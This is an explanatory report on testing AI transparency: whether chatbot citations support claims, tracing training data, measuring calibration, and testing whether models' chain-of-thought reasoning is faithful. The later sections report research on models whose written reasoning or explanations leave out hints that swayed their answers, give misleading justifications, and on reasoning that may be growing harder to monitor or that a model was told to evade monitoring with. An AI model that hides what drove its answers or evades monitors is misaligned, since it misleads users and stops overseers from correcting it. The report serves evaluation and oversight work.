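The links in an answer show only part of what the model used. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Most claims based on search results came from pages the chatbot cited, but some came from pages it retrieved and did not cite. Other claims had no basis in the results and probably came from the model's memory. Distinguishing these from claims based on uncited pages requires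 a log of the retrieved pages.

Links can also be misleading. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases.

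More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may make the models' citations look worse than they are. An AI judge decided whether each page supported the claim, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. They also counted a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every uncited sentence before it. If a model wrote three sentences and the link was a source only for the last, the judge could mark the other two as unsupported.

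Other tests have given different results. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports that 40 to 68 per cent of AI search engines' citations were accurate, and up to 79 per cent of those from agents that write long research reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, on which OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78 per cent and Claude with search scored 94 per cent. The tests use different questions, models and rules for matching links to sentences, so an assessor should compare two providers only on the same test.

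A claim can overstate a source that partly supports it. For example, a report might state that a drug works and cite a trial that found this only in adults under 60. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for such claims in reports by seven systems. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and counter-evidence. An AI judge then scored how far the claim exceeded the evidence.

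Across four sets of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol materially overstated 25 to 27 per cent of its claims, compared with 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. One likely cause is that some systems barely read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited.

An assessor can detect an invented web address by clicking on it, but has to read the cited page to see whether it supports the claim. A sample of fifty claims, each checked by a person against the full source, would be more informative than the number of links in a report.

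### Obstacles to tracing training data

**Undisclosed data.** Outsiders can't search the training data or rank its texts because they lack access to it, the same problem that stopped COMPL-AI's data tests. The public summaries are far too coarse to help. For example, *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) names the pretraining data of its OLMo models in a table of data sources, but has only a dash for the Llama 3 models.

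A provider could remove much of this obstacle without publishing its data. Liu and colleagues note that their method works for any model if the provider has the full training data, so OpenAI or Anthropic could run the search and show users only the matches. Providers have a reason to refuse, because the matches would sometimes expose copyrighted text or personal details.

TrackStar's index of 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes. A similar index for OLMo 2's training data would be almost nine times as large, even with only one entry per document. LoRIF would shrink the index but would still require calculating a gradient for every document. Li, Le and colleagues tested LoRIF on at most 3.8 million examples, and OLMo 2's pretraining data has about 800 times as many documents.

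Many answers may have no single source, however good the tools for finding one. In the eight examples that Grosse and colleagues plotted for their largest model, no text they scanned would have multiplied the answer's probability by as much as 2.7, and few would have raised it by more than about a tenth. They concluded that many texts had contributed to each answer.

Texts can also work together in ways that individual scores don't show. Suppose two texts say that a village is in Powys, two others say that Powys is in Wales, and the model needs one of each to name the village's country. All four texts are equally important, so each gets a score of 1/4 and any two add up to 1/2, but only four of the six possible pairs let the model answer. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same structure to show what is lost by adding up scores. *Elucidating the Design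 Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant and distracting texts both make attribution less accurate.

Grosse and colleagues studied only pretraining, although the answers they examined came from an assistant that had gone through further training. In their large models, Li, Le and colleagues studied only fine-tuning data. Neither study can show how the biographer's book and the conversation about Newton combined to produce the sentence about barnacles. A model trained on problems with checkable answers also learns from its own attempts, so part of what shaped it was never in any collected document.

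### What full openness allows

| Task | Closed model | Open weights only | Weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for a sentence | Provider only | Provider only | Anyone |
| See how one extra training step on a text changes an answer | Provider only | Anyone | Anyone |
| Rank the training texts by estimated influence | Provider only | Provider only | Anyone with enough computing power |
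| Retrain without a text | Provider only | Provider only | Anyone who can pay for it |
| Check whether cited pages support a claim | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |

If only the weights were open, the biographer could train the model for one extra step on her book and see whether it became more likely to produce her sentence. This would show how training on the book can affect the model, but not whether the developer had used it. With Olmo 3, she could search the training data for the book.

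Some developers also publish intermediate versions of a model, which lets outsiders study how the influence of training texts changes during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates the influence of individual texts at different stages of training for the Pythia models, without retraining any of them. Each Pythia model has 154 published versions and 300 billion tokens of known training data.

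For a closed model, an assessor should record the biographer's questions about training separately. If she asks whether the data contains her sentence, the assessor should enter "withheld by the provider", because a suitable search tool exists. If she asks which texts caused the answer, the assessor should enter "no validated method at this scale", as they would for Olmo 3.

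## Testing whether a model's confidence can be trusted

Nobody can yet tell the biographer which texts produced the chatbot's sentence about barnacles. A reader may want to know only how likely the sentence is to be right. If the chatbot gave a reliable probability with each claim, the reader would know which claims to look up.

Guldimann and colleagues relied on this idea when they used calibration as a proxy for interpretability in COMPL-AI. A loan officer who knows which "high risk" ratings are reliable will interpret them more accurately than one who treats them all alike.

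### How the error becomes a score

COMPL-AI's two tests use different kinds of confidence. In the trivia test, which uses questions from the TriviaQA collection, the model writes an assessment of its own answer. In the emoji test, from the BIG-Bench collection, the software instead shows the model three solved examples and a new row of emojis, then reads the probability the model assigns to each permitted film title.

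Both tests then calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on.
2. For each bin, work out the average confidence and the share of correct answers.
3. Take the gap between these two numbers, ignoring its sign.
4. Average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 with a confidence of 0.6. If 70 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

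Higher COMPL-AI scores are better, so the suite has to reverse the ECE, for which lower is better. Guldimann and colleagues don't give a formula for this in their description of the two tests, but for toxicity and bias, where lower is also better, they subtract the result from 1. If they did the same here, an ECE of 0.15 becomes a score of 0.85, and Qwen1.5-72B's score of 0.43 on the emoji test means an error of 0.57. An assessor should confirm the formula in the code before converting a published score back into an error.

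### Choices that change the result

The number of bins affects the ECE because gaps in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6, and that 80 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second are right. With two bins, both gaps are 0.1 and so is the ECE. With a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0.

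Too many bins cause the opposite problem: they can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. A bin with one answer has an accuracy of either 0 or 1. If each answer had its own bin, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence was always close to 0.7 would show an average gap of about 0.42 between confidence and accuracy. Researchers have no common rule for choosing bins. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal intervals plus an extra bin for answers with a confidence of exactly 1, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) puts the same number of answers in each of ten bins.

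A model's calibration error depends on how its confidence is measured. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 difficult factual questions and measured its confidence in three ways: the probability the model stated, the token probabilities when it judged its answer true or false, and the number of answers that agreed when it was asked each question 16 times. On a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that penalises large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily, the error was at least 0.70 for the first two methods and 0.25 for repeated sampling.

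None of these methods is always best. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which stated confidence was more reliable than token probabilities for models trained on human preferences. Good token probabilities don't help the loan officer if her software shows only "high risk". She then has to judge from the wording of the draft letter how firm the rating is.

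The difficulty of the questions also affects the result. Michael and colleagues asked eleven models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years. The true probabilities came from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34 per cent and the true probability was under 10 per cent. When the margin was 20 years, their confidence was 81 per cent and the true probability was 92 per cent. The models were thus overconfident on the harder task and underconfident on the easier one, a pattern psychologists have also found in people. A provider could therefore make the same model look overconfident or underconfident by choosing the questions.

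For the same reason, ECE partly measures how much a model knows. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models that are always 100 per cent confident. The more accurate one has the lower error, although both have the same confidence in every answer. If COMPL-AI subtracts the error from 1, such a model scores 0.90 for interpretability when it gets 90 per cent of the trivia questions right. Yang and colleagues found that when they controlled for accuracy, for instance by using only questions that two models both got right or both got wrong, the model that had seemed better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated.

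Finally, testers have to decide what to do when they get no usable number. Many commercial APIs hide token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could not obtain any from OpenAI's o3, and those from DeepSeek were unusable. Claude 3 Opus has no interpretability score in the 2024 results. Guldimann and colleagues mention API limits as a reason for missing results in general. Such limits would explain why Claude has no result for the emoji test, but it is less clear why it also has none for the trivia test, which, as they describe it, needs only two ordinary prompts.

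Models also sometimes reply "maybe" or refuse to answer. Michael and colleagues dropped such replies and kept only the questions that every model had answered properly, which reduced a set of 230 logic questions to 86. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted each refusal as a random guess with 25 per cent confidence. They argue that leaving refusals out would favour the models that refuse most often on hard questions.

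### How well calibrated recent models are

Developers rarely publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports cover dozens of benchmarks, but the two researchers found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI had included some in its GPT-4 report.

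Outside tests mostly find that models are overconfident. Across six sets of questions, the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were 88 per cent confident on average and right 79 per cent of the time.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 newer models. Some had answers that a model could hardly have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who guessed among four options with a confidence of 25 per cent would get 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1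 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, though it was newer than several models that beat it. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, however, so these differences are not purely differences in calibration.

On much harder questions, even a very capable model can badly misjudge its own ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, it put its chance of success at 62 per cent on average, but solved nine, or 10 per cent. Solving nine open problems is a remarkable result in mathematics, yet the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51.

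A mathematician could still reasonably have used the model's estimates to rank the problems, but not to predict how many it would solve. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 per cent chance, and 5 of the other 70. Because it solved only nine problems in total, the size of the difference in success rates is uncertain.

### The effects of instruction training and long reasoning

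Much of the overconfidence appears after pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that even small models that have only been pretrained are well calibrated on questions they answer directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction training. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but raised ECE by 13.1. Almost everyone uses instruction-trained models with a chat format, which marks what the user and the model each wrote. Adding that format raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

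One likely cause, according to research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing.

The evidence on long reasoning looks contradictory. In the life-expectancy test, reasoning models had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that, on problems with several solutions, long reasoning reduced the ECE of every model family by at least 18 points compared with short reasoning, though it stayed above 56 per cent for open-source models. However, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes small models whose confidence rose faster than their accuracy when they reasoned for longer about trick questions.

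Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that also process images, found that reasoning usually made token probabilities less reliable. In one case the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning made agreement between repeated answers a better guide in all sixteen combinations of model and test where a comparison was possible. Michael and colleagues' explanation is that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next C is almost certain, whether or not the reasoning was good. An assessor running something like the emoji test on a reasoning model should therefore not take its confidence from the final token's probability.

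Developers can also train models to be better calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method that rewards models for both answering correctly and expressing suitable confidence. On questions that require combining several facts, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.34 to 0.23 with almost no change in accuracy.

But calibration error can fall without the model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied the same method to the same model with mathematics problems. The ECE fell, but the model was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its stated confidence had only shifted among a few frequently used values. On a harder set of problems, its accuracy was 39 per cent lower than on an easier set, but its confidence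 was only 10 per cent lower.

### Perfect calibration without information

The simplest way to get a perfect ECE is to give every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. The model with an ECE of 0.15 gets 60 of its 100 answers right, so it could assign 60 per cent confidence to every answer. The table compares this constant confidence with the model's original confidence and a corrected version. It includes the AUC, the ranking measure used for watermarks, which here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, with ties counting half.

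| Confidence in the two groups of 50 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (constant) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 (corrected) | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |

The constant version beats the original on both ECE and the Brier score, but it doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. Of the three measures, only the AUC shows this problem. *CALIBER* (2026) reports all three for that reason, and an assessor should do the same. COMPL-AI's interpretability score uses only ECE, so the constant version would get full marks.

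Confidence can also be accurate on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose the bank's software gives every rating a confidence of 80 per cent, and is right about 738 of 900 employees and 62 of 100 self-employed applicants. It is then right about 800 of 1,000 applicants, so its calibration is perfect overall, but its ratings of self-employed people are right only 62 per cent of the time. To detect this, the bank would need a separate calculation for each group that matters.

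The bank may not be able to measure calibration on its own cases, because that requires knowing which answers were right. If it refuses everyone the software rates "high risk", it never learns which of them would have repaid. It could test the software on old loans, but those went only to people it had accepted. The draft refusal letter has no single right answer to compare it with.

There is also reason to doubt that a model's confidence scores are probabilities in the ordinary sense. Matta and colleagues used questions with two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Giving the model the answer to the first step can only make the question easier, yet its confidence, measured by repeated sampling, fell in 31 per cent of cases.

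Even if the bank solved all these problems, the loan officer still would not know what led to a rating. Confidence only indicates how likely a rating is to be right, and a system can reach the right rating by using factors that the law forbids.

### What a good score allows

The best defence of the measure is that people often need to know when to rely on an answer more than how it was produced. Most people who take an umbrella because of a 90 per cent chance of rain couldn't explain the forecast. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90 per cent of the time. The one that assigns low confidence to its errors is much more useful than the one that assigns similar confidence to its errors and its correct answers.

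Accurate confidence figures can make a large difference to human oversight. Suppose the software rates 1,000 applications, 700 with a confidence of 95 per cent and 300 with 60 per cent, and that both figures are accurate. It makes 35 mistakes in the first group and 120 in the second. A senior officer who reviews only the 300 doubtful cases sees 120 of the 155 mistakes. If she picked 300 cases at random, she would see about 47.

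Calibration is also more practical to check than an explanation. An assessor who has the right answers can check a model's confidence against them without seeing inside the model, but may have no such way to check a plausible explanation.

The defence succeeds on reliance, because calibrated confidence that the officer can see is good evidence that the provider has met Article 14's requirement to help her avoid trusting the software automatically. But it does not show that she can interpret the output, which Article 13 requires, and it gives the bank nothing to tell a refused applicant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat why an answer deserves trust as a separate question, and hope that tracing answers to training data will eventually help with it.

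A good result lets a deployer use the model's confidence to estimate the error rate for groups of similar cases and to decide which cases to review. The result applies only to the model version, kind of confidence and type of question tested. Someone has to repeat the test after a model update or a change in the type of question, such as from trivia to loan files.

The assessor should report the ECE together with the AUC, the number of bins and the questions used. The assessor should leave interpretability marked "not measured" unless someone has tested whether the people who use the output understand it. For the loan software, a tester could show thirty loan officers a set of ratings, ask them what "high risk" means and what could have led to it, and count how many answer correctly.

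## Testing the explanations a model gives for itself

A calibrated confidence of 90 per cent means that about 90 per cent of such ratings are right, but a refused applicant wants to know why she was rated high risk. If the loan officer asks the language model, it will almost always give a sensible reason, such as her four job changes in three years.

The model generates this reply as it does any other text, from a context that now includes the application and the rating. The reply may not describe the computation that produced the rating. Someone who had never used the model could write the same sentence after a quick look at the application.

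Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then generate the answer with that text in their context. This reasoning can therefore influence the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards, but it does not have to. The application alone may already make "high risk" almost certain, whatever reasoning the model writes first.

Reading an explanation shows only whether it is plausible. Testing whether it is also faithful requires changing something and seeing what happens to the output.

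### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers add a cue that should not matter:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as having influenced the model. They drop all other cases.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

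The score is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of them, the score is 25 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They put misleading features into prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted to fit the pattern, but their written reasoning did not mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied the test to models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to questions from two standard exams. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of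 space did not cause the omission.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which recounts both studies, reports a similar test of 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference to it.

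How often the model acknowledged a hint in its reasoning depended heavily on the kind of hint. It acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9 per cent, and a claim that it had given the same answer before only 35.5 per cent. A note in a loan file that an earlier check had rated the applicant "high risk" resembles the claim about an earlier answer.

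These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly. A second judging procedure, which began with a keyword search, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent and raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to report. An assessor who repeats the test should run every version several times.

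For a bank, the most important result is that models mention the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A rough keyword count found a mention in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, but a final answer may be too short to contain it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that the same model answered medical questions with a single token 62 per cent of the time. Whatever the reason, a customer who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

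### Cues in retrieved documents

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but loan software gets much of its information from documents it fetches. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two placements on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cue was a user preference, such as a conservative outlook. It appeared either in the user's message or in a fetched document, and it was either stated outright or left for the model to infer from material such as emails. One task concerned a county vote on resettling refugees.

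The researchers required the reasoning to state a decision to fit the answer to the preference, not just mention the cue. On all 15 models, the reasoning met this standard less often when the same words came from a fetched document instead of a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between message and document ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

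Gema and colleagues found that instructing the models to say how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. The gap in unreported influence narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed because the models more often failed to report the influence of cues in the user's message.

Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also looked for answers that followed a preference. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, and giving it the reasoning as well as the answer added at most 0.02. The preferences were political, so these numbers don't carry over to loan decisions that follow a postcode. But if the software being assessed fetches its data, the assessor should put the cue in the fetched file, because a cue typed into the prompt may make the reasoning look more complete than it is.

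### Removing a step

A second test changes the reasoning instead of the question. Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". They also gave the model each sentence alone and counted how often it was enough to produce the original answer.

For many well-known models, few of the steps they wrote affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote detailed diagnoses for 486 medical questions, but deleting a single step changed its answer less than 2 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, the figure was 0.1 per cent. In mathematics, by contrast, deleting a step changed DeepSeek-R1-70B's answer 92.5 per cent of the time.

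A model can score low even when its answer depends on its reasoning. If an applicant has missed three payments and also owes more than she earns, either fact may justify a refusal, so deleting one may not change the decision. In a related case, Kimi-K2.5 needed to write something out to solve most of a set of maths problems, but hardly any single step was indispensable. It solved 96 per cent of the problems when it wrote out steps and 2 per cent when it did not, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only about 1 per cent of the time.

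High scores need checking too. Basu and Chakraborty take the 88 per cent necessity of OpenAI's o4-mini on the film reviews as a sign of genuine reasoning. But a review could only be positive or negative, so random guessing would match the original answer half the time, whereas o4-mini matched it 1.6 per cent of the time when given a single step. Possibly the model often returned no usable answer and the test counted this as a change. The result for DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics is more convincing, because a maths problem has many possible wrong answers.

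### When the task needs the reasoning

The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that a hard task forces the model to use it. A model that cannot multiply two long numbers in a single step has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can check. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this case in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025).

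Basu and Chakraborty found some support for it. They wrote artificial film reviews and tested three models whose steps had seldom mattered. Necessity was between 3 and 18 per cent when a review contained a single clue, and between 28 and 35 per cent when the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". Loan applications often contain conflicting evidence too, such as a good salary and a missed payment.

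Models can write misleading reasoning even when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

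The argument from necessity also gets weaker as models can do more without written reasoning. According to OpenAI, the range of tasks that GPT-6 Astra can complete this way "is greatly expanded". A risk rating is only a word or two, and a capable model may not need written steps to produce it. The reasoning in a loan file could therefore be less reliable than the reasoning in a long calculation, even if the same model wrote both.

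### Using an explanation to predict other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests produce less evidence as models improve, because better models are misled by fewer hints. They propose testing whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next.

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. Age must have mattered, and a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should have prepared a reader for the second. In the test, a separate predictor model sees the first case and its answer, and guesses the answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

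(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of errors that the explanations remove. If they raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Most pairs came from real records that differed in one or two details. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human participants, whose results Mayne and colleagues also describe as positive.

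This is evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they describe the model's internal workings, because explanations by a different model that had given the same answer did almost as well. For the leading Claude models, the score was 30.2 per cent with their own explanations and 28.0 per cent with another model's. Most of the benefit apparently came from information that any competent observer would have guessed.

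Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The principle was clear and respectable, but following it would have meant continuing in both cases.

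A variant of this test asks the model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, first built a system that finds odd behaviour and tests 5 to 15 edits of the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused it.

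Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on such results to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source they had not seen in training. But when two small models were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The researchers therefore found no sign of special self-knowledge. Training models to write full explanations worked less well, since the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

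The two studies reach different conclusions about whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider could not learn, but any advantage is small in both. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens without asking for a prediction.

### When the provider hides the reasoning

Several large providers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for withholding the full text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

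Seeing only a summary of the model's reasoning affects some tests more than others. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, an assessor can't tell whether the full reasoning also left it out. Assessors outside the company can't delete steps they can't see, so the step-removal results for o4-mini and GPT-5.4 concern only the steps in the visible answer. The prediction test still works because it requires only the explanation that users receive and the model's answers.

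Davies and Bearman want developers to give the full reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators. Developers in a pilot project have already shared it with the evaluation group METR under agreed terms. A bank or a small software company would not normally qualify, so it would have to rely on what such evaluators publish.

In an audit of disclosures up to mid-October 2026, Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported only partial information about faithfulness. None published a full set of tests, which would have to cover three failures. Hint tests check for reasons that the model made up to fit an answer. Tests that alter reasoning steps check for text that helps the model without describing its computation. Tests that reword the reasoning check for hidden codes. If performance drops although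 the meaning is the same, it depended partly on the exact wording.

Full access to a model's reasoning would not solve the whole problem, because the reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI said the evidence came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no hidden codes. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative.

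### The applicant who changed jobs

The bank writes to the refused applicant that it considers her income unstable because she has had four jobs in three years. She did have four jobs, and she knows that lenders care about job history, so she accepts the decision. She stays in a job she dislikes for another year and applies again.

An inspector who doubts the letter can take the original application from the log, change one detail at a time and run each version 100 times. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

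| Change to the application | "High risk" in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 94 |
| One job for three years instead of four | 92 |
| Postcode of a wealthier district | 23 |
| Both changes | 21 |

A steady job makes almost no difference to the result, and a gap of two runs in a hundred could easily be chance. The postcode accounts for nearly the whole result. The letter is clear and the fact it mentions is correct, but it gives the wrong reason for the refusal. If nothing else changes, next year's application will probably fail too.

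Changing one factor at a time can mislead when either factor is enough on its own to produce the rating. If the rating stayed at 94 after either change alone but fell to 21 after both, then both the job history and the postcode counted, and the letter would be incomplete rather than false. The inspector therefore needs the last row of the table before accusing the bank of giving a false reason.

The edited file also has to be consistent. If the postcode changes but the street and town do not, the rating might change because of the contradiction rather than the new postcode. One safeguard, borrowed from Mayne and colleagues, is to search the bank's records for real applicants who differ in only one or two details. Another is to make a change that should not matter, such as a different date format, and see how much the rating moves anyway.

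This test is more useful to the bank than any of the three research tests because it checks the reason the customer was given. It doesn't require access to the model's hidden reasoning or weights. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one automated investigation at $1 to $2, although it would be higher for an expensive model. The test can establish that the postcode changed the rating, but not how the model interpreted the postcode, such as whether it treated the district as a sign of low income. Establishing that would require evidence from inside the model.

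### What TRACE measures

Companies that want to monitor explanations continuously can now find products and frameworks that promise a single score. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes an "Explainability Debt Score", the share of sampled decisions for which no available explanation reaches a set quality. An explanation's quality has three parts:

- Half depends on whether a few factors account for most of the prediction.
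- Thirty per cent depends on whether SHAP and LIME, two standard methods for estimating how much each input contributed, rank the factors in a similar order.
- Twenty per cent depends on whether similar decisions get similar explanations from one week to the next.

The score measures whether explanations are concentrated, consistent and stable, but not whether changing the named factor changes the decision. Explanations can therefore get full marks for agreement and stability even if two methods name the same wrong factor every week. Pathak cites research showing that a biased model can be built to fool both SHAP and LIME, and leaves to future work the question of how to stop companies gaming the score.

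The evidence comes from one fraud-detection system that read tables of transaction data. Its score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 in a year. By then, according to Pathak, auditors had found decisions that nobody could explain adequately. According to the paper, a breach was predictable six months ahead, but 0.23 is still below the paper's limit of 0.25. The forecast also doesn't fit the published figures, because at the stated rate of 0.008 a week, the score of 0.17 in week 26 would have reached the limit in week 36, not in week 50 as projected.

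Pathak also treats Article 13 as a duty to explain individual decisions on demand, whereas Article 13 requires output that deployers can interpret. Pathak takes the duty to have been in force since August 2026, but the Omnibus had already postponed the article. A version of TRACE for language models is only planned. It would have to allow for answers that vary from run to run, so a changed explanation would not necessarily be a fault.

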